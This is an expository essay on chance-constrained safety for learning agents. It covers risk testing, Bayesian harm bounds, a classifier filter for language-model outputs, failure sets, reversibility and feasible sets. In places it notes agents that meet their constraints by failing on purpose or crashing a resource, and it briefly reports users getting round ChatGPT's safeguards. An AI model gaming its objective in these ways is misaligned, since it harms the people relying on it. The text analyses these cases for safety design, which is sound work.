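Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk of failure is below a small level δ takes about 3/δ runs without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes about 50 per cent more runs, but cutting the risk level by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That evidence gives only about 63 per cent confidence. For 95 per cent, the car would have to drive about three million miles without an intervention.

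Testing whether an aircraft meets the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures would take about three billion flight hours, or more than 340 years of non-stop flying by 1,000 aircraft. This is impractical, so engineers analyse the parts instead of testing whole flights. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how redundancy helps. If two sensors each miss a pillar on one flight in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss it on only one flight in a million. The tester can then check each sensor with about 3,000 flights instead of checking the pair with three million. But the errors may not be independent, because a glass pillar could be hard for both sensors to detect.

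### What a passed test depends on

A test that allows no failures rejects many good policies. A drone with a true risk of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the limit, would pass the 299-flight test only 74 per cent of the time. If the tester allows one failure and extends the test to 473 flights, the confidence is still 95 per cent, but the same drone passes 92 per cent of the time. The tester has to fix this rule in advance, because adding flights only after seeing a failure would give a bad policy a second chance to pass.

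Testing many policies causes a similar problem, which matters in reinforcement learning because training produces a new candidate at every update. If a team tests 20 policies that each have a risk just above one per cent, the chance that at least one passes the 299-flight test is about 64 per cent. The team should therefore test its final choice on fresh runs. But much worse policies rarely pass. One with a five per cent risk would pass about once in 4.6 million tests.

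The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the tester makes 299 flights over ten days and the weather alone determines whether a day's flights are safe. The test then contains only ten independent trials. If all ten days are safe, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 26 per cent of days are unsafe.

Finally, the test conditions must match those the drone will meet in use. Prashant and Easwaran state this assumption explicitly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that it can fail if other drivers get used to autonomous cars and become more aggressive around them. People may also look for failures on purpose, and ordinary test runs cannot bound that risk, however many are done. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

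### Risk averaged over beliefs about the dynamics

An agent that is still learning can't wait for millions of test runs, but it can estimate risk by averaging the predictions of several models of the dynamics, weighted by how probable each model is given the data so far. Suppose a drone's agent assigns a 90 per cent probability to a parcel being light and 10 per cent to it being heavy. If the risk of a flight is 0.1 per cent with a light parcel and 8 per cent with a heavy one, the average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.89 per cent, so the flight meets a one per cent limit.

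If the drone carries a different parcel each time and the probabilities are right, it will fail on about 0.89 per cent of flights. But if it carries this one parcel 1,000 times without changing its policy, it will fail about once if the parcel is light and about 80 times if it is heavy.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a more cautious estimate of harm. They assume that one theory is correct but do not know which. Averaging the theories' predictions can underestimate harm if the correct theory predicts it and most others do not. Relying on the theory that predicts the most harm would be safe, but it would give implausible theories too much influence. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider only cautious theories that are also plausible given the data.

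Their simpler method multiplies each theory's probability by the risk it predicts, and uses the risk predicted by the theory with the largest product. For the parcel, the products are 0.0009 for light and 0.008 for heavy, so the estimate is the heavy theory's 8 per cent and the agent rejects the flight. They prove that after enough independent observations from a fixed process, this estimate is never below the true risk. The proof does not show how many observations are enough.

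An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its earlier choices affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues propose another method:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Use the highest risk that any of the remaining theories predicts.

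Raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 excludes the heavy-parcel theory and lowers the estimate from 8 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

The guarantee depends on p₀, the probability the agent gave the true theory before seeing any data, which must be above zero. Bengio and colleagues prove that for any q between 0 and 1, the probability of the true theory never falls below q × p₀, with confidence of at least 1 − q. When this bound holds and α is smaller than q × p₀, the true theory always stays on the list, so the highest predicted risk is at least the true risk. If the agent rejects every action with an estimated risk above one per cent and q is 0.05, the guaranteed limit on the chance of harm from the next action is six per cent, because the bound's five per cent chance of failure is added to the one per cent threshold.

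The experiments used an agent that had up to 25 turns to choose among ten actions with unknown average rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the system exploded and the episode ended. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories, so 95 per cent confidence would require an α below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, a very small α led to few explosions, but the agent rejected almost every action and earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. Worst-case planning over an uncertainty set, which ignores how probable each theory is, can be even more cautious.

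When Bengio and colleagues let the agent take any action with a risk of up to 0.1, explosions were common even when the agent knew the true theory, because 25 actions that each carry a 0.1 risk give about a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

### Testing a classifier of unsafe outputs

Chance constraints can also apply to the outputs of a language model. *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety check added to an existing AI model. The model proposes several actions or responses, and a classifier labels each one safe or unsafe. The system picks the best candidate whose estimated probability of being unsafe is below the user's limit. If no candidate qualifies, it uses a default, such as refusing to answer.

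To estimate that probability, the system needs labelled examples that show how often the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly passes 2 per cent of harmful responses and correctly passes 90 per cent of harmless ones, and that 20 per cent of all responses are harmful. By Bayes' rule, the share of passed responses that are harmful is

(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0055

This meets a one per cent limit. If half of all responses were harmful, the share would rise to about 2.2 per cent with the same classifier, which is above the limit. The user has to supply the overall share of harmful responses, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that figure.

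Kim and colleagues allow the same labelled data to train and test the classifier, which would normally make its error rate look too low. To compensate, they count a harmful example as missed if a small change in the classifier's output would have let it through. The size of this change depends on how densely the data cover the possible inputs, and the method assumes that similar inputs produce similar outputs.

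The data requirement can be very large. Kim and colleagues prove that keeping both kinds of classification error below a level e takes at most a constant times e^(−2m) examples on average, where m is the number of input dimensions. Halving the permitted error multiplies this bound by four for a one-dimensional input and by about a million for a ten-dimensional one. Since this is only an upper bound, the real requirement may be smaller.

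The language test used OPT-1.3B, a small model that the researchers had already trained to be helpful and harmless. It generated 16 candidate responses to each prompt, and a smaller model classified them. The labelled data contained 688,908 items. The share of unsafe responses stayed below each limit the researchers set, and the system balanced helpfulness and safety better than OPT-1.3B alone. It also outperformed one version of a simpler method that discards responses a conventionally trained classifier rejects, and was competitive with another version. A larger AI model both supplied the safety labels and evaluated the final responses, so the system met the limits according to that model's classifications, which may differ from a person's.

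Kim and colleagues also tested the framework on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. Under very strict limits, the robot entered a hazardous area three times in 10 million actions, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 times for a standard constrained method with similar reward. Those actions made up 10,000 runs, so at most three runs failed. If the runs were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is no more than about 0.0008 per run. The training data included millions of unsafe examples, all from simulation.

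In the language test, the limit applies to each response. A service that answered a million prompts a day could therefore meet a limit of 0.001 and still give about 1,000 harmful responses in that time.

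## Does a chance constraint capture what people mean by safety?

A user can state a chance constraint exactly and test whether a policy meets it, but people may want something more when they ask for a safe machine. The case for the constraint has four steps:

1. Some outcomes are unacceptable, whatever the reward.
2. The user can list these outcomes as states.
3. The world is uncertain, so no policy can exclude them completely.
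4. A safe agent is therefore one that makes them improbable enough.

The conclusion matches how safety engineers use the word. Motet (2017) describes safety as the absence of unacceptable risk, usually expressed as a threshold. The Swedish Transport Agency quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level".

### Unacceptable outcomes with acceptable probabilities

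A chance constraint is a compromise between banning every chance of a death and banning only certain death. The first ban seems to follow from the view that no reward can justify a death, but it would keep the drone on the ground, because almost every action carries some chance of one. The second would forbid almost nothing. Under a chance constraint, no reward can make a policy acceptable if its risk is above δ, but risk below δ carries no weight.

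Philosophers disagree about whether strict priorities make sense under risk. A *lexical* ranking compares options on the most important value first and uses lesser values only to break ties. A drone that followed one would minimise the probability of a death and consider deliveries only when choosing between equally safe policies. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that such a model either permits cyclical choices, leads to paralysis, or gives extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value. But *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, and *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) defends moral absolutism with the tools of ordinary expected utility theory.

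A chance constraint avoids paralysis because it requires no further reduction in risk once the risk falls to δ. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) compares two simulated policies. The first maximised the probability of reaching a target without entering a forbidden area. The second only had to keep that probability above a set level, and it stayed closer to the centre of the map as a result. It scored −1,367 on a measure that penalised distance from the centre, while the first scored −3,509.

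Tiny differences in risk can still decide whether the constraint allows a policy. With a limit of one per cent, it rejects a policy with a risk of 1.01 per cent, even if that policy would deliver a thousand times as much medicine as one with a risk of 0.99 per cent. The result also depends on how the user groups the risks. Two drones with independent crash risks of 0.8 per cent each pass separately but fail together, because the chance that at least one crashes is about 1.6 per cent. The same difficulty affects a proposal, discussed in *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022), to let absolutists ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty.

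These objections are serious if δ is supposed to mark a moral boundary, but they matter less if δ is an instruction to a machine. The user has already weighed lives against deliveries in choosing δ, and the constraint stops the agent from exceeding that risk to get a larger reward. So the first step of the argument holds for the agent, but not for the user.

### Scratches and deaths

Suppose one flight in 100 scratches a shelf under one policy and kills a bystander under another. If both outcomes are in the failure set and δ is 0.01, both policies satisfy the chance constraint.

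Many risk analysts avoid this by combining probability with severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced risk analysts to a definition of risk as expected harm, such as the average number of deaths. Transportstyrelsen shows a simpler version, a grid that multiplies a probability score by a severity score, each from 1 to 3. The most likely minor harm and the least likely severe harm both score 3, so frequent scratches can count the same as a rare death.

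Nested failure sets keep the two apart. Let F₁ contain every harmful outcome, F₂ only those that at least wreck the drone, and F₃ only those that injure a person. The user then sets a separate limit for each:

P(the run enters F₁) ≤ δ₁, P(the run enters F₂) ≤ δ₂, P(the run enters F₃) ≤ δ₃

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) note in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that their planning method accepts any number of safety constraints at once, at different levels.

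Nested limits also bound the average harm. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that a scratch costs at most £10, a wreck £1,000 and an injury £1 million. Charge each run £10 for entering F₁, a further £990 for entering F₂ and a further £999,000 for entering F₃. The charges add up to at least the harm done, so

average harm ≤ 10δ₁ + 990δ₂ + 999,000δ₃

With limits of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.0000001, the bound is about 30p per flight. With only the first limit, the bound would be £10,000, because every failure could be an injury.

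This only partly answers the objection. The constraint still counts a broken finger and ten deaths the same if both are in F₃. The user can add more sets, but the most severe set will always count everything beyond its threshold the same. The strictest limits are also the hardest to test, since testing a limit of one in 10 million requires about 30 million flights without an injury.

### Being able to come back

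Some situations are bad only because there is no way out of them. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a skier who goes down into a valley that has no lift. The skier may be unhurt the whole way down. They therefore define safety as the ability to return:

1. The agent leaves its home state and follows an outbound policy.
2. At some random moment, its operator recalls it.
3. The agent switches to a return policy.
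4. The outbound policy is safe if there is a return policy that brings the agent home with at least a stated probability.

They also argue that a list of safe states and actions cannot define safety, because the danger may depend on how often the agent uses them. Suppose a drone has a 0.4 per cent chance of getting stuck each time it lands on a certain ledge. If the total risk is limited to one per cent, two landings are acceptable but three are not, so the ledge itself is neither safe nor unsafe. This objection applies to a bare list of permitted states, but not to a joint chance constraint with "stuck" in the failure set, because that constraint limits the total risk across all the landings.

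Moldovan and Abbeel also require the agent to know how to get back. Suppose a drone enters a room with two one-way exits. One leads home and the other to a sealed shaft, and the drone has no idea which is which. A way home certainly exists, but any return policy has only a 50 per cent chance of working.

Averaging over the possible dynamics can hide such traps. For example, a drone might face a door that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of opening the door, so a drone that keeps trying is certain to get out, when its true probability of getting out is only 50 per cent.

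Finding out whether a safe policy exists under this definition is NP-hard, which means that probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every large case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter constraint that is easier to compute. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. They measured how much each policy reduced the uncertainty in the rover's height map:

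| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Without a limit, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest of these limits more than doubled what it learned. A limit of 0.98 based on the averaged model did no better than no limit.

Researchers in automated planning define a similar idea without probabilities. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a plan *weakly* reverts an action if, from every possible outcome, it might lead back to the state before the action. It *strongly* reverts the action if it can end only in that state. A drone that enters a gusty shaft may be able to get out, which makes the move weakly reversible, but its owner probably wants strong reversibility.

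An agent can also return after doing serious harm. If every state is reachable from every other, every policy is safe by Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, including one that knocks over a pedestrian and then returns. The user therefore needs a failure set as well. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines a failure set with the requirement that the agent can return. Its algorithm predicts which states meet the safety condition, and visits only those that the agent can reach and from which it can safely return to states already judged safe.

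*Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a method that reverses damaging steps after they happen. In a standard grid test with a cliff, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8 per cent and raised the average reward by about 55 per cent. A simulator can restore an earlier state exactly, but on a real machine the method can help only with steps that are physically reversible, so it could not undo an injury to a pedestrian.

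### Removing a hazard from the machine

The argument's third step, that no policy can exclude every unacceptable outcome, is usually true of a given machine. Moldovan and Abbeel also reject certainty as a requirement, because there is nearly always a small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system.

But the user can change the machine. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists four common practices in safety engineering, the first of which is removing hazards. For example, engineers prefer fireproof materials to flammable ones kept at a low temperature. Similarly, an enclosed rotor cannot cut a bystander's hand, whatever policy the drone follows. A chance constraint limits which policies the existing drone may follow, so a user who starts by choosing δ may never consider enclosing the rotors.

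### Spending the whole allowance

A chance constraint accepts any risk of failure up to δ, so it doesn't reward the agent for reducing the risk further. Suppose one policy has a risk of 0.1 per cent and earns 100 points, and another has a risk of one per cent and earns 100.01. With a limit of one per cent, the agent chooses the second policy, which is ten times as risky and earns only 0.01 points more.

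The exact algorithm that Schmid and colleagues published in 2023 does the same by weighting its mixture of two policies so that the overall risk is exactly δ.

A second round of optimisation can reduce risk further within the limit. The learner first finds the highest reward, R, that any policy can earn within the limit. Among the policies that meet the limit and earn at least R − ε, it then picks the one with the lowest risk. With ε set at 0.1 points, the agent in the example would choose the 0.1 per cent policy. The user has to choose both δ and ε, the most reward they would give up for extra safety.

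### After the first failure

Because only a run's first violation counts, the agent has no reason to limit the damage afterwards. In the 2023 paper's fishing problem, a stock that fell below 13 units had almost no chance of recovering. When the stock was at high risk, the exact policy tried to catch whatever remained. The policy based on Boole's inequality incurred a penalty for every step below 13 units, so it protected the stock until near the end of the 100 steps and then deliberately crashed it. Someone who asked for a 75 per cent chance of preserving the stock would not want either policy.

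By the researchers' own account, the formulation suits tasks that start afresh after each run. A board game does, but a fishery does not.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require that whenever the agent is in a safe state, it has a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying safe for the next T steps. The constraint therefore applies again to a drone that strays into a safety margin and recovers, but it does not restrict what the drone does while outside the safe set. Risk can also accumulate, because the limit covers only T steps at a time. With a limit of one per cent over 40 steps, the risk of leaving the safe set at some point in 1,000 steps could reach about 22 per cent.

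### Failing on purpose

The agent may even choose to fail. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example, in which an agent chooses once between two actions. One costs nothing and always fails, and the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The user requires success on at least 25 per cent of runs and wants the lowest average cost.

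Let q be the probability that the agent chooses the costly action. It then succeeds on a fraction q/2 of runs, at an average cost of q. The requirement q/2 ≥ 0.25 means that q must be at least 0.5, and the average cost is lowest when q is exactly 0.5. The best policy therefore chooses each action with probability 0.5, so on half of all runs it takes the action that is certain to fail. It fails on 75 per cent of runs overall. If it always took the costly action, it would fail on only 50 per cent.

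The constraint permits this because the average cost includes failed runs, so a failed run with a low cost brings the average down. Counting failed runs is reasonable when failure means that an office gets a little too warm, because the energy saved is a real benefit, but it makes no sense for an airline to treat the unburned fuel as a benefit of a plane crash.

The 2026 paper therefore minimises the cost of successful runs only. If the method excluded only the cost of failures, a robot on a high-cost detour could crash to keep its cost out of the total. To prevent this, the method can also exclude high-cost successful runs, which then don't count towards the required success rate either. In the two-action example, it can exclude any successes beyond the required 25 per cent. Always taking the costly action then scores as well as tossing the coin, and a further step selects the safer of the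 two.

The researchers tested both formulations on a simulated delivery robot that had 15 steps to reach a target. A run failed if the robot entered a forbidden area or did not arrive in time, and the robot had to succeed with a probability of 60 per cent. The cost was the sum of the robot's speeds over the run, a stand-in for battery use. The table gives average costs over 1,000 runs of each policy:

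| Map | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

Under the standard formulation, most failures were robots that stayed near the start and never delivered anything. The other robots took long, cautious routes. On the map with a slit, allowing more failures did not lower the cost of the standard policy's deliveries and only increased the number of robots that stayed near the start. Under the new formulation, robots failed while attempting risky shortcuts, and the cost of successful deliveries was between 1 and 24 per cent lower. The average cost over all runs was higher on every map because failed runs no longer had a cost close to zero.

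Whether the new behaviour is safer depends on what the failure set contains. The test put a robot that stops at the start, which harms nobody, in the same category as one that clips an obstacle on a shortcut and may injure someone. A user who cares mainly about collisions might prefer the standard policy, but should limit collisions and missed deliveries separately either way.

The new method also provides no incentive to limit damage after a failure. It gives failed runs no weight, so once a run has failed, every action is equally good under its objective.

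The results in the table come from dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step using known dynamics. The team also trained policies for the new formulation with reinforcement learning. These behaved similarly but didn't reduce cost as much. On the map with a slit, for example, the learned policy never used the slit, and its successful deliveries had a cost of 16.30. On three of the four maps, the learned policy's successful deliveries had a slightly higher cost than those of the standard policy from dynamic programming.

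### Tossing a coin over danger

The best policy may also randomize at every step, instead of once at the start of a run. Shen and colleagues prove, under mild continuity conditions, that their constraint always has an optimal policy that chooses randomly between at most two actions in each state. The actions and their probabilities can vary from state to state. If δ is zero, no randomization is needed.

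In one simulation, a point had to reach a goal beyond several dangerous regions, with a risk limit of 17 per cent. The direct route through the middle was too risky, so a deterministic policy took a detour and earned an average reward of 0.87. The coin-tossing policy sometimes went through the middle and otherwise took an even more cautious detour. Over 1,000 runs, it had the same 17 per cent risk and earned an average of 1.83. Above a limit of about 22 per cent, the deterministic policy could also take the middle route, and the coin-tossing policy lost its advantage.

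Choosing at random between a strict policy and a loose one gets more reward than a single policy with the same average risk when the reward rises faster and faster as the limit loosens. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, Shen and colleagues found that mixing two policies raised the reward only over ranges of the limit where the reward curve bent upwards. Their tests limited expected cost, not the probability of failure.

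Their practical algorithm trains policies under several limits and picks two of the policies to mix. It chooses the weights as though each run followed one policy throughout, but then picks between the two at random at every step. Switching like this can be riskier than following either policy alone. If one policy passes to the left of a pillar and the other to the right, a drone that keeps switching may hit the pillar.

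The coin toss differs from a random gust because the agent observes the result of the toss before it acts, although a bystander who faces a one per cent risk may not care which of them it comes from. If the coin selects a route with a four per cent risk, the agent can still take a safer one, so flying the selected route means knowingly exceeding the one per cent limit. The agent has no such choice about a gust. Lotteries can be a fair way to share a burden that someone has to bear, but nobody has to bear the extra risk here.

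The user can rule out such gambles by requiring every action the agent might select to meet the limit, though the agent may then earn less. In the earlier example of three drone routes, a coin toss between the cautious and bold routes earns 60 points on average, while the middle route, which has exactly the permitted risk, earns 55. For a parcel service flying over people, five points seems little to give up for never knowingly exceeding the limit. Moldovan and Abbeel also removed the randomness from their policies, though mainly because it made the rover wander. Whenever a policy proposed several actions, they took the one that scored best on safety.

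### What the intuition still demands

People also expect a safe machine to protect them when its designers have miscalculated. Hansson argues that a low estimated probability is not enough for safety, because the estimate may be wrong and engineers cannot put a meaningful probability on every kind of error. *Safety and decision-making* (2006) similarly argues that the concept of safety should include how uncertain our knowledge is.

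A small chance that a risk analysis is wrong can outweigh the risk it calculates. Suppose the calculated risk of a crash is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the real risk is one per cent. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure.

Hansson uses the Titanic as an example. Its hull had 16 watertight compartments, and four could flood without danger. People believed the ship was unsinkable, so it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson then imagines a new ship whose calculated risk of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should still install them.

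Nested failure sets would not require the lifeboats. If the calculated probability of sinking is already below the limit for deaths, the ship passes without them. A conditional requirement would do better. For a drone, it might be

P(nobody is hurt, given that the drone crashes) ≥ 0.99

As well as limiting how often a drone crashes, engineers can require that at most one crash in 100 injures someone. This second requirement applies however unlikely a crash is supposed to be, and engineers can test it by crashing drones into dummies. It cannot replace the limit on crashes, because an agent could meet it by adding many harmless crashes to a few harmful ones. If the crash limit is one flight in 1,000, meeting both requirements should mean that at most one flight in 100,000 injures someone. If crashes turn out to be 100 times as common as the limit allows, but the protection against injury still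 works as tested, at most one flight in 1,000 should injure someone. Without that protection, it could be one in ten.

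## Why some safe sets cannot be kept even with known dynamics

A user can specify any safe set and risk level, but there may be no policy that satisfies them. This can happen even when the agent knows the dynamics exactly, because its brakes or rotors may be too weak for its current state or the disturbances it meets.

### A car that can no longer stop

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the failure set is contact with the wall, the car is still in the safe set when it is 20 metres away, but it will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second even if it brakes immediately at full force.

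The *feasible set*, or *viability kernel*, contains only the states from which some policy can keep the agent in the safe set. To be in it, this car must be at least v²/16 metres from the wall, where v is its speed in metres per second. That is about 6 metres at 10 m/s, 25 metres at 20 m/s and 100 metres at 40 m/s. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that any state outside the kernel leads to failure in finite time.

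Even inside the feasible set, some actions make failure unavoidable. A car exactly 25 metres from the wall can still stop, but if it coasts for a tenth of a second, it will be 23 metres away and too close to stop. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore defines a *feasible zone* of state-action pairs. Every state in the zone is safe, and every pair leads to a state that also has a pair in the zone, so the agent always has a safe action. The zone shrinks as the agent becomes less certain of the dynamics.

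A planner that looks only a short way ahead can leave the feasible set even though its plans pass every check. Suppose the car is 17 metres from the wall and its planner checks only the next second. Full braking covers 16 metres in that second, so the plan passes, but it leaves the car one metre from the wall and still moving at 12 metres a second. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a state *endlessly feasible* if every plan that passes the check leads to a state where some plan passes again, and so on forever. In this example, the planner can ensure endless feasibility by looking slightly further ahead than the car's stopping time.

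The feasible set also differs from the set of states that a particular policy can handle. A cautious driver who never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, although the car can stop in 25. Hao and colleagues define a separate feasible set for each policy. In an emergency-braking test, their learned policy stayed safe from every state they evaluated and performed on average 1.05 per cent below the optimum. The learned boundary followed the true one over most of the state space.

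### When disturbances have a maximum

The car's feasible set depends only on its brakes. Most machines also have to cope with disturbances, which can make a small safe set impossible to keep. Let x be a drone's distance from the centre of a corridor, in metres, with negative values to the left, and suppose that

x′ = 2x + u + w

where x′ is the position at the next step, u is the agent's correction and w is a gust. The correction can be at most 1 in either direction and the gust at most 0.25. The factor of 2 makes the drone unstable, like a stick balanced on a hand, because any error doubles unless the agent corrects it. The safe set is every position within r of the centre.

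The feasible set for zero risk follows in four steps:

1. If the drone is within 0.5 of the centre, the agent can cancel 2x completely. The next position is then just the gust, so it is within 0.25.
2. If the drone is further out, the best correction is the full 1. In the worst case, the gust pushes outwards, and the next distance from the centre is 2x − 1 + 0.25 = 2x − 0.75.
3. This is no greater than x only if x is at most 0.75. From further out, the worst gusts double the excess over 0.75 at every step. A drone that starts at 0.76 can be beyond 2 after seven of them.
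4. The gust can move the drone anywhere in a range 0.5 wide. If r is below 0.25, the safe set is narrower than that range, so no correction can guarantee that even the next position will be safe.

| Safe set | Feasible set for zero risk | Share of the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 of the centre | Within 0.75 | 7.5% |
| Within 1 | Within 0.75 | 75% |
| Within 0.5 | Within 0.5 | 100% |
| Within 0.2 | Empty | 0% |

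When r is above 0.75, widening the safe set does not enlarge the feasible set, because rotor strength determines the feasible set's boundary. When r is between 0.25 and 0.75, the two sets are the same. These results are for an unlimited run, but over 100 steps the boundary is so close to 0.75 that the difference doesn't matter. If the gusts could exceed 0.5, the feasible set would be empty however wide the corridor was.

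Allowing a little risk enlarges the feasible set. Suppose the corridor extends 2 metres on each side and every gust between −0.25 and 0.25 is equally likely. A drone that starts outside 0.75 fails only if the gusts keep pushing it outwards before it gets back:

| Starting distance from the centre | Lowest possible chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | 0 |
| 0.76 | less than one in a million |
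| 0.83 | about 1% |
| 0.875 | about 7% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.25 or more | 100% |

A user who accepts a one per cent risk can therefore let the drone start about 8 centimetres further out than one who accepts none. Accepting much more risk allows only a little more distance, because the risk rises quickly beyond that point.

Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, study sets in which a controller can keep the state with a given probability. They show that if the agent can stay in such a set forever with that probability, the set contains a smaller one that the agent can stay in regardless of disturbances. In the corridor, the positions within 0.75 of the centre form one such smaller set.

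### When disturbances have no maximum

Now suppose the drone is easier to control, so that

x′ = x + u + w

and the agent can make a correction of any size. The gust w follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so large gusts are rare but no size is impossible. The best policy always aims for the centre, with u = −x, and the next position is then just the gust. No policy can do better, because aiming to either side would make it more likely that a gust carries the drone out.

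If p is the probability that one gust stays within r, the probability of staying safe for 100 steps is p¹⁰⁰:

| Half-width of the safe set, r | Chance of leaving at one step | Chance of failing within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4.6% | 99% |
| 3σ | 0.27% | 24% |
| 3.89σ | 0.01% | 1% |
| 4σ | 0.006% | 0.6% |
| 5σ | 0.00006% | 0.006% |

For a risk level of one per cent, r must be at least about 3.89σ. If σ is 5 centimetres, the corridor must extend about 19.5 centimetres on each side of the centre. This limit comes entirely from the gusts, because the agent can return to the centre from anywhere in one step. Starting positions are therefore all feasible in a wider corridor and all infeasible in a narrower one.

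A small change in the corridor's width has a large effect on risk. Narrowing it from 4σ to 3σ makes failure nearly 40 times as likely, while much stricter risk limits require only a moderately wider corridor. Keeping the risk at one per cent for an hour, or 36,000 steps, takes about 5.14σ, and cutting it to one in a million over 100 steps takes about 5.73σ.

A risk level of zero is impossible for any bounded safe set in this example. Wherever the agent aims, normally distributed gusts have some probability of carrying the drone out. At a half-width of 10σ, that probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ per step, which is negligible in practice but not zero. The feasible set for δ = 0 is therefore empty even over a single step.

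The normal distribution rules out zero risk because it has no maximum, although real gusts do. If an engineer cut the distribution off at 5σ, a corridor of that half-width would be feasible with no risk, provided that real gusts never exceeded 5σ.

### Computing the safest policy first

In both examples, the safest policy was easy to find. In general, the user can test whether a problem is feasible by ignoring the reward and computing the highest probability of safety that any policy can achieve. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, give this test for known dynamics. Let Vₖ(x) be the highest probability of staying safe from step k to the final step N, starting in state x. The calculation works backwards:

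V_N(x) = 1 if x is safe, and 0 if not

Vₖ(x) = the largest average of Vₖ₊₁ over the next state that any action can give if x is safe, and 0 if not

If V₀ at the starting state is at least 1 − δ, some policy meets the constraint. If it is lower, no policy does, even one that uses memory or randomness. The method Schmid and colleagues use to find the best policy also needs a policy that is strictly safer than required and has a finite average cost.

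Suppose a drone has two moves left. It can squeeze past a shelf now, with a one per cent chance of a collision, and then hover in the open with no risk. Or it can turn into a narrow passage, which is safe at this step but carries a five per cent risk at the next. Working backwards, V₁ is 1 in the open and 0.95 in the passage, so V₀ is the larger of 0.99 × 1 and 1 × 0.95, which is 0.99. The problem is feasible for δ = 0.01 but not for δ = 0.005. The safest policy takes the action that is riskier at the first step, so comparing only the first-step risks would lead to the wrong choice.

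If the constraint applies to the average over starting states, the user must also average V₀ over those states. Suppose a crash is unavoidable from the starting states of five per cent of flights. Then no policy can keep the average crash probability within a one per cent limit.

An agent that starts in a state that passes the test may later reach one that fails it. Gao and colleagues therefore remove every state whose highest probability of safety is too low, recompute the probabilities with the remaining states as the safe set, and repeat until there is nothing more to remove. From any state in the final set, the agent can stay in that set for another N steps with the required probability. With finitely many states and actions, the procedure ends after a finite number of rounds, though the final set may be empty.

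The test takes too much computation when there are many variables. A drone's position and velocity take six numbers, and a grid with 100 values for each has a trillion cells. A learner can instead search for the safest policy by trial and error, as Geibel and Wysotzki's learner did for the feed tank. Finding a policy with a measured risk below δ is good evidence that the problem is feasible, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

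### Two aims for one learner

A chance constraint cannot help the learner choose between actions once failure is certain. The car 20 metres from the wall has a risk of 1 under every policy, so the constraint does not favour braking over accelerating. Several recent methods therefore give the learner one objective inside the feasible set and another outside it.

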